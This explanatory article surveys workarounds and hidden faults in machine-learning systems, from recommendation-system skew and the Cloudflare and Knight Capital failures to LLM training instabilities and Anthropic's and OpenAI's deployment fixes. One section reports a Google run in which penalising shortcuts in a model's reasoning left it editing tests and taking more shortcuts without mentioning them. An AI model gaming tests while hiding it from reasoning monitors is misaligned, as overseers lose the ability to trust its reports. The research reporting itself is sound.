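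At Meta, the skew came from stored descriptions of videos. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines an early stage of ranking for Instagram Reels, which has to score about a thousand videos within a fraction of a second. To save time, the live system looked up a numerical description of each video that it had calculated in advance, whereas during training the model always calculated the description afresh. The stored descriptions could come from a version of the model that was hours old. About 4% of videos had no stored description, so the system gave them a fixed low score. This affected new videos most, because only 10–20% of those posted in the previous 15 minutes had a stored description. An hourly full refresh also replaced some recent descriptions with older ones.

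Meta found that the model's prediction error was 5–12% higher in use than in training. Its engineers then redesigned the system so that training writes the same copies that the live model reads. The gap fell from 12.11% to 1.64% for predicting which videos later stages would select, but only from 5.24% to 3.42% for predicting which videos people would share. Most of the gap in predicting shares therefore had other causes. Na and colleagues suggest that these include rounding of the stored numbers and the handling of videos without a copy.

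Late records can cause skew even when training and live serving use the same code. Suppose someone finishes a video at 12:00 and asks for recommendations at 12:10, but the record of that video doesn't arrive until 12:20. The live model makes its recommendations without the record, but engineers will include it if they later build the training data from everything that happened before 12:10. *USDB* (2026), which describes a storage system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, names mismatched viewing histories as a primary reason ByteDance's models often improve in offline tests but get worse in live ones. The new system therefore tracks which records were available to the live model.

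Others save the live inputs directly. *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that does this and reports that over 99% of features now match between training and use. According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), engineers at LinkedIn rescored the live system's requests offline and compared the results, which revealed numerous bugs in the live software. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that some features, especially those calculated over a window of time, are still out of date even when the code matches and the timing is correct.

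All of these companies rank content or advertisements, and most describe the problem in order to present their own solution. They make a good case that skew is common in large recommendation systems and can cancel the benefit of a new model, but they offer little evidence about how common it is elsewhere.

### Exceptions in the configuration

A learning system's configuration consists of settings that control, for example, which features it uses and which data it trains on. Sculley and colleagues report that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, yet researchers and engineers often treat these lines as an afterthought and may not test them. The paper gives examples of problems these settings must handle. One feature has wrong values from 14 to 17 September, and another does not exist before 7 October. A third needs different code before and after 1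 November because the log format changed. A fourth is unavailable in the live system, so engineers must use two substitutes there. Anyone training a model on that autumn's data has to know about all four.

A Pinterest model for ranking advertisements had learned to rely on signals that were missing from the live system, such as how often people visited an advertiser's site, according to a summary of the company's engineers' findings in sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026). The signals were in the training logs, but nobody had added them to the settings that controlled what the live model received. Its live performance improved once engineers corrected the settings.

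### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a learned model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program, and a configuration file lists the model's features. On 18 November 2025, a faulty version of this file disrupted much of the network for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

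A database query generated the feature file every five minutes. It retrieved the columns of a particular table but did not specify the table's database. This caused no trouble while the query had access to only one database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions to improve security and reliability, which also gave the query access to a second database containing the underlying tables. The query then returned columns from both databases, so the feature file contained duplicates.

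To save time, the software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model used only about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which does not explain how about 60 features became more than 200.) The software detected the excess, but the next piece of code was written as if loading the file could not fail, so it crashed when it received an error. The same software handled customers' traffic, so visitors to their websites saw error pages.

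The faulty file that caused an outage in the new version of the software also made the older version, which some customers were still using, give every request a bot score of zero. The older version did not crash, but customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many human visitors. This silent failure suggests that removing the size check would not have been enough.

The fault spread quickly because Cloudflare sent each new file to its entire network within minutes, so that it could respond to new kinds of bot. It was also hard to diagnose because the permissions change reached the database cluster gradually. The query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 an earlier version had restored most traffic.

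Neither the query nor the memory limit was a kludge, since nobody had written them to hide a fault. The query was the kind of data dependency Sculley and colleagues warn about. It relied on an unstated assumption about permissions, and no tool warned the engineers who changed those permissions that a model's input would change too. McGlohon reports in *Demystifying ML in Production* that failures on Google's machine-learning platform also usually have ordinary causes, such as poorly checked releases and unexpected interactions between systems.

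In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it now releases such files gradually and that its servers keep the last working version if they cannot read a new one. It found that this outage and another on 5 December 2025 shared a weakness: code that assumed its inputs would always be valid.

### Abandoned branches and Knight Capital

The easiest way to try a new method is often to add a branch to the live program, with a switch that selects the old method or the new one. Each branch takes little work to add, but teams often leave the branches in place after the experiment ends. Even ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone is likely to test.

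Sculley and colleagues illustrate the danger of old code with Knight Capital, an American brokerage that they say lost $465 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of obsolete experimental code. The US securities regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives a loss of over $460 million and describes the code as a discontinued function, not an experiment. The system routed share orders and was not a learned model, but a learning system can contain old code of the same kind.

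The function, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop when it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, the firm moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. To activate the new code, they reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no setting attached to orders. A technician installed the new code on seven servers and missed the eighth.

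On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. The system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, Knight's software had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders with the flag made them malfunction too.

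## Shortcuts in training large models

Like Knight's engineers, teams that train large language models are often under pressure to act before they have found the cause of a problem. A training run can occupy hundreds of GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) for months, and stopping to investigate wastes expensive computing time. Many common remedies therefore get the run going again but leave the cause unknown.

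### Loss spikes

At each training step, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a batch of text, and the program calculates the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. The program then calculates the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Software called an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far they move.

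The loss normally falls slowly during training, but sometimes it jumps suddenly. Engineers call this a loss spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training the language model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones last longer and can lower a model's test scores almost to the level of random guessing.

The usual protection is gradient clipping. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a chosen limit $c$, the program shrinks it to that length:

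$$g_{\text{clipped}} = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. With a limit of 1, the program divides every entry in a gradient of length 4 by 4 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. This limits the damage one strange batch can do. Clipping works the same way whether a large gradient comes from garbled text, a learning rate that is too high or a faulty chip. It is a sensible precaution when used from the start, but it becomes a kludge when a team lowers the limit to stop spikes that nobody has explained.

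Clipping does not prevent every spike. *COPUS* (2026), a paper about choosing batch sizes, reports that Google saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, in 2022. After each one, the team went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. Meta had similar trouble with OPT in the same year and lowered the learning rate before restarting. The largest OPT model had 17 loss explosions, according to the slides for *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of training errors. These remedies kept the runs going, but a team can use any of them without knowing what caused the spikes.

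One possible cause is a learning rate that is too high for the shape of the loss. Take a single weight whose distance from its best value is $x$, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, or steepness, of the valley. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of training gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.95 and the curvature $\lambda$ is 2.5, each step multiplies the weight's displacement $x$ from the minimum by −1.375. The weight overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started, so the loss rises. At a curvature of 2.01, the multiplier is −0.91 and the weight gradually settles. The weight settles only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is about 2.11 here.

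In a real model, the curvature changes as the weights move. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this in a model with two weights whose product has to match a target. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and this spike moves the weights to a flatter part of the loss surface. The curvature there is 2.01 and training is stable again, so the spike ends without intervention. The paper also cites small experiments that reproduced two other instabilities, one in the scores that control how a model draws on earlier tokens and one in the scores for the next token. It does not establish which mechanism explains the spikes in large runs.

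COPUS identifies the cause of some of its own spikes, which appeared when the batch size increased. The learning rate rose at the same time, but the optimiser was still scaling its steps by an average of earlier gradients, so the steps were too large until that average reflected the new gradients. These spikes all disappeared within a few steps.

Recent training reports describe more selective remedies. According to COPUS, some systems now roll back automatically, but only after a wide spike. Ling's developers cancel the update that caused the spike and mix its data into later batches. They believe that spikes usually come from particular combinations of data and optimiser state, so a batch that causes a spike at one point may be harmless later. This wastes less than PaLM's method because the run doesn't repeat 100 steps or lose the data. It is still a workaround, and Ling's developers say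 that spikes are difficult to eliminate completely.

Skipping a batch can also hide a broken machine. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) studies GPUs at ByteDance that sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error. These chips can pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. If one of them caused a spike, skipping the batch would remove the spike, and the team might blame the text and keep using the chip. ByteDance's diagnostic system finds the defective chip by repeating the same calculation with the same data, and it has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

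### A fault in the clipping code

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained in 2022. Jiang and colleagues describe how its developers tried to stop loss explosions by applying gradient clipping and changing the number format from FP16 to BF16. Both formats store a number in 16 bits. FP16 cannot hold anything above about 65,500, while BF16 can hold numbers as large as $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ but rounds them more coarsely. The change therefore removed one likely cause of the explosions, numbers too large to store. But the BF16 optimiser the team used had a bug in its clipping code.

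BLOOM was too large for one GPU, so its developers split most layers across several. Each GPU held a full copy of the LayerNorm layers, the small layers that rescale numbers between the large ones, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. They drifted apart because a bug caused only the first GPU to clip the gradients for these layers, which means scaling down any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1 and a gradient of length 4, the first GPU would have used a quarter of the gradient while the others used all of it.

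Nothing crashed and the loss looked normal, so the fault went unnoticed for 10 days, until the developers found it while investigating another error. They could have missed it until the end of the run, when someone would have had to combine the copies into one model. The run used 384 GPUs and took three and a half months.

Jiang and colleagues give differing accounts of how long the repair took: 12 days for diagnosis and repair in one place, nine days for merging the weights in another, and four days in their slides. Merging was a workaround, because the copies had already learned different things. To estimate the damage, the researchers reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging its copies changed the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000, so the harm grew the longer the bug went unnoticed.

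Engineers can expose the fault by comparing the LayerNorm weights on different GPUs after each step and raising an alarm if they differ, but it is hard to know in advance that this is the right check. Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that finds such rules by observing programs that work properly. In these programs, most pairs of weights on different GPUs do not match, because they belong to different pieces of a split layer. The rule "weights match" failed 38 times for every time it held, so a tool that kept only rules with strong statistical support would have discarded it. TrainCheck instead looks for a condition that separates the matches from the mismatches. It found from a run on two GPUs that weights have to match if they belong to a layer that is not split.

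The researchers then reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. It also found six bugs that nobody had reported. To see where such errors come from, the researchers collected 88 cases with known causes. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. The cases were well documented and came mostly from public bug reports, so these shares may not hold for training as a whole.

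Other tools look specifically for errors in how a program divides training among machines. *TTrace* (2025) found all 11 known silent bugs its developers had reproduced from two widely used NVIDIA libraries, plus three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks the divided program against the model's logical specification. This is possible because splitting the calculations across GPUs should leave the result unchanged.

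### Two programs with the same weights

The coarser rounding of BF16 causes problems in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In this stage, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most teams use one program, a sampler built for speed, to write the answers and another, the trainer, to calculate how to change the weights. Both load the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but their arithmetic differs slightly.

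The order of addition alone can change the result. Suppose one program adds 0.003 to 1 three times, while another adds the three small numbers together first and then adds their sum to 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. The first program rounds back to 1 after each addition and ends with 1. The second adds 0.009 to 1 and gets 1.0078. In FP16, whose numbers are eight times closer together in this range, both programs get 1.0088.

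Even a single program may add the same numbers in a different order at different times, because a GPU splits a long sum into parts and may split it differently when it handles 8 requests at once instead of 64. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a maths problem, in which the sampler produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the trainer gave a 56% probability to a colon and a new line after "states".

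Small differences can compound because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the trainer's probability for each token is 0.999 times the sampler's, then for an answer of 5,000 tokens the ratio is

$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007$$

The trainer would assign the whole answer a probability about 150 times lower than the sampler did. In practice, the ratios for individual tokens fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. If deviations of this size were random and independent, the ratio for the whole answer would typically lie between 0.93 and 1.07. But the deviations do not cancel completely, because the sampler more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does.

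The mismatch matters because the training method assumes that the answers came from the trainer's own probabilities. If the sampler produces some answers too often, those answers have too much influence on the weights. The mismatch resembles the skew at DoorDash and Meta, except that it distorts the training itself.

### Weighting the answers

The standard patch gives each answer an importance weight, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Suppose the sampler writes a certain answer 2% of the time and the trainer would write it 1% of the time. The answer then counts half as much. With exact weights, the training signal is right on average. But an answer that the trainer considers 20 times more likely than the sampler does would count 20 times and could dominate the update. Engineers therefore truncate the weights at a limit $C$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the estimated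 gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\min\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},\, C\right) A(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the sampler's probability, $\pi$ is the trainer's, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}$ is the average over answers the sampler generates. $A$ is how much better the answer scored than expected, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The limit makes training steadier, but the signal is no longer right on average.

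Many systems weight each token separately instead. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. In the example above, each token would get a weight of 0.999, which changes almost nothing, although the correct weight for the whole answer is 0.007.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these patches with changing the number format. They chose 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training method should raise the model's accuracy on them to nearly 100%. Where the table gives two figures, they come from different training frameworks.

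| Method | Number format | Best accuracy in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| Truncated weight for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| Weight for the whole answer, ignoring answers above the limit | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Weight for the whole answer, no limit | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The stable BF16 method scored 34% on problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, and FP16 scored 39%. The mismatch for whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16. With FP16, the choice of correction made hardly any difference, which is good evidence that the corrections had mainly been compensating for rounding.

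The patches also have drawbacks that a change of format avoids. They need an extra pass of each answer through the trainer, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of the training cost. They also leave a mismatch in arithmetic after training, because the weights are tuned to the trainer's arithmetic but users receive answers from software like the sampler.

Coarse rounding, which Qi and colleagues call the root cause, is only part of the problem. It would do no harm here if both programs did the same sums in the same order, since both would make the same errors. FP16 reduces the effect of the differences between the programs without removing them, and one of the two frameworks still had occasional numerical spikes in FP16. FP16 also brings back the limited range that BLOOM's developers had escaped, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models might overflow it. A related problem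 is that some gradients are so small that they round to zero. Standard software reduces this by multiplying the loss by a large number and dividing the gradients by it afterwards.

### Making the two programs agree

Another way to remove the mismatch is to make the trainer and the sampler calculate in exactly the same way. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* does this with a sampler called VeXact, which runs the same model code as the trainer and uses batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at any batch size. VeXact's probabilities then match the trainer's to the last bit.

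The researchers compared VeXact with an ordinary sampler on a model with 30 billion weights. With the ordinary sampler, the model improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on AIME 2024. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on AIME 2024. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin training.

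The training method compares each token's new probability with its old one, which the trainer commonly recalculates. When a smaller model was trained this way with the ordinary sampler, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps and later to almost zero. With VeXact, it stayed at about 0.93. Engineers usually watch for trouble by measuring how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones on average, but for the first 700 steps this measure stayed close to its level in the VeXact run.

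Taking the old probabilities from the sampler did not solve the problem either. The reward dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there. In a separate test, 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction, meaning that a token from a good answer became less likely after the update or a token from a bad answer became more likely. The update improved the trainer's version of the model but did not always improve the sampler's version. With VeXact, every token moved in the right direction.

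VeXact is somewhat slower because a fixed order of addition prevents the GPU from using the fastest order for each batch. A patch may be good enough where that speed matters. In the same study, a combination of existing corrections closely tracked the run without a mismatch, although showing this required VeXact as a reference. Models that send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, have a further problem, because a rounding difference can change which experts they use. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a fix in which the trainer replays the sampler's choice of experts.

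### Samplers with out-of-date weights

Identical arithmetic does not prevent a mismatch if the sampler and trainer have different weights. To save time, many systems let the sampler keep writing with old weights while the trainer updates its own. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) compared the mismatch from old weights with the mismatch from rounding in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. One sampler stored its numbers in eight bits, and another used 16 bits but kept its original weights throughout. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

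| Correction | Eight-bit sampler | Out-of-date sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model solved 8.2% of the problems before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date 16-bit sampler. Score centring is a newer patch for mismatches between the sampler and the training program. When the two programs agree, the gradients $\nabla \log \pi$ average to zero over all possible next tokens. A mismatch leaves a remainder that shifts the weights whichever token the sampler picks. Score centring subtracts this remainder.

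Either patch repairs most of the damage from rounding, but even both together recover only part of the damage from old weights. Li and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. The rounding error stays about the same size throughout training. The gap between old and new weights grows with every update, and whatever error a patch leaves in one update makes the next gap larger. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, importance weights worked until step 11 and then lost their grip, because a few answers had come to dominate. A standard measure of this, for $n$ weights $w_i$, is the effective share of the sample:

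$$\frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_n)^2}{n\,(w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2)}$$

The share is 1 if all the weights are equal. With nine weights of 1 and one of 10, it is 0.33, so ten answers carry about as much information as three. Li and colleagues propose copying the trainer's current parameters to the sampler whenever the share falls below one half, which temporarily removes the cause. In the larger model, this prevented collapses that their other corrections had not. In the smaller model, it scored 31.7%, no better than the 32.0% from the two patches together. The runs were short and the test had only 64 puzzles, so small differences in these scores mean little.

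### A penalty on the model's reasoning

A reward can also be wrong even when every program calculates it correctly. A model learning to program may find a shortcut, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. Engineers call this reward hacking. They can penalise it, but the penalty has to apply to what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before an answer.

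Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives these figures for a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts themselves also increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

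In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although Google reports only one run of each kind. A team that applied such a penalty on purpose would be adding a kludge, because the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, and the faulty test would still reward it for taking the shortcut.

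In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning. It uses the programs' alarms to find and fix weaknesses in its training environments, such as tests that a model can edit. Mowshowitz thinks reasoning is becoming harder to monitor anyway, and that indirect pressure from training may be one reason.

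## Workarounds in deployed language models

A trained language model is a set of weights, which other programs must turn into answers. These programs choose each token, direct requests to servers and add standing instructions to the prompt. Engineers patch them while people are using them, and a patch can hide faults its author didn't know about.

Anthropic's Claude ran with a workaround for eight months. In August 2025, the company's engineers fixed the underlying fault and removed the workaround, and some of Claude's answers got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to a second fault that the workaround had hidden.

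### How a model chooses a token

To choose the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often unlikely tokens appear. Above zero, the software divides each token's score by $T$, converts the results to probabilities, and picks a token at random according to them. At a low temperature, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. At zero, the division is undefined, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead.

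A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the unlikely ones would together produce occasional nonsense. Anthropic therefore uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. Sorting the tokens by probability is slow because Claude is too large for one chip and the calculation is split across tens of them. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds the $k$ most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of them. Those mistakes should hardly matter, since the model rarely picks such tokens.

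Losing the token at the top is far worse. Suppose a model has written "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.90, "grey" 0.06 and "clear" 0.04. If the software loses "blue", it divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.10, so that they add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.06}{0.10} = 0.60, \qquad \frac{0.04}{0.10} = 0.40$$

The model now writes "grey" 60% of the time instead of the 6% it should. The sentence still makes sense, but a similar change could break a computer program. When the model assigns a 99.9% probability to a closing bracket, nearly every alternative is a syntax error.

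### The patch of December 2024

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In December 2024, its engineers discovered that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Anthropic's software calculates the probabilities in BF16, a coarse 16-bit format. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so 0.4120 and 0.4125 both become 0.4121. But the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits, and a default setting allows the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, to save time by leaving some steps in 32 bits. One step may then use a rounded number while another uses the same number unrounded.

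In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest token probability in 32 bits as 0.4125. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the 16-bit values. The top token's 16-bit probability is 0.4121, so this step discards it. In Anthropic's software, the steps gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

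The workaround left this mismatch in place. By August 2025, engineers had reproduced it in a small program and realised that the compiler was behaving as intended. They had wrongly assumed that every step would use the same precision.

### What the patch had hidden

In late August (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision problem. The engineers believed they had removed the cause, so they also removed the workaround, as the usual advice about technical debt recommends.

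However, the approximate top-k operation also had a bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. The December workaround had accidentally been hiding this bug too. As in a correction cascade, a genuine repair made the output worse, but here no other team had built on the fault, and coordination would not have helped. Both faults produced the same symptom, and the workaround suppressed it regardless of which fault caused it. The first fault explained everything the engineers had seen, so they had little reason to look for another.

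The bug was also hard to reproduce because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code for that model on 4 September. Users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic withdrew the code for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model. The company does not say how many answers the bug spoiled.

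Anthropic permanently fixed the problem by using an exact top-k operation and doing more of the arithmetic in 32 bits. It had chosen the approximation because the exact version was once far too slow, but its engineers found during the investigation that this was no longer true. The exact operation treats tokens near the top-p threshold slightly differently, so Anthropic advises that a few customers might benefit from retuning top-p.

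### Two other faults in the same weeks

Two other faults, neither of them a kludge, made the first one harder to find. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 began going mistakenly to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could handle a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the software that shares requests among servers, sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

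The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Some people therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

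The other fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Suppose Sonnet 4 answered 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. The overall score would be 79.84% with 0.8% of requests misrouted and 76.8% with 16% misrouted. But a user whose requests all went to the wrong servers would see the full 20-point drop.

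Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow response. Its evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms also differed between models and platforms, so they seemed to have no common cause. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with the load-balancing change made the same day. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and it planned to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

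### A word limit in Claude Code

The quickest way to patch a language model is to add a sentence to its prompt. This takes minutes, while retraining can take months. But unlike an ordinary line of code, which does nothing until the program reaches it, the added sentence can influence everything the model writes.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes the complaints to three changes, only the last of which was a prompt patch.

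The first was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and some complained that the model seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

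The caching bug, introduced on 26 March, was an ordinary programming error. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so again at every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug also stopped the software from reusing saved input, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early.

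This bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's staff could not easily reproduce it because a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. An unrelated experiment on the company's servers also complicated the investigation. As with the December patch, a change made for another purpose had hidden a fault that the engineers did not know about. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

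The prompt patch addressed the tendency of a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write too much. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a command or reads a file) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality.

When the complaints continued, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. A drop on one evaluation among several is modest evidence, but it is plausible because, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so a limit on length could also remove some useful thinking.

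Anthropic reports that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so a test of the line by itself could have missed the problem. The line was added in response to Opus 4.7 but was also used with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company now tests every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model separately and has told its developers to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model.

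### Goblins in the prompt and in the weights

Prompt patches are also limited when training caused the behaviour. OpenAI changed both the prompts and the training to address its trouble with goblins, so the two approaches can be compared.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later found that answers in the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. This could suggest that the personality's prompt was the cause, since it told the model to be playful.

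GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the personality's prompt had removed the trigger for most of the mentions but not the learned tendency to make them.

OpenAI's training records show that as mentions of goblins became more common in answers written under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by almost the same proportion in answers written without it, although only the Nerdy answers earned the reward. Some of the model's answers then became examples for further training, which could strengthen the habit in the next model. An instruction in a product's prompt cannot break this loop, because it does not change the reward or the examples.

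The line against goblins in Codex's prompt has a narrower effect than the changes to training, because it doesn't apply when a program calls GPT-5.5 with a different prompt. OpenAI's account is clearer about what caused the goblin mentions than about how well the training changes worked, since it gives no count of them for a model trained entirely after those changes.

### Grok's obsolete instructions

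Instructions can also take effect again after a company has stopped using them, much as Power Peg did at Knight Capital. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation.

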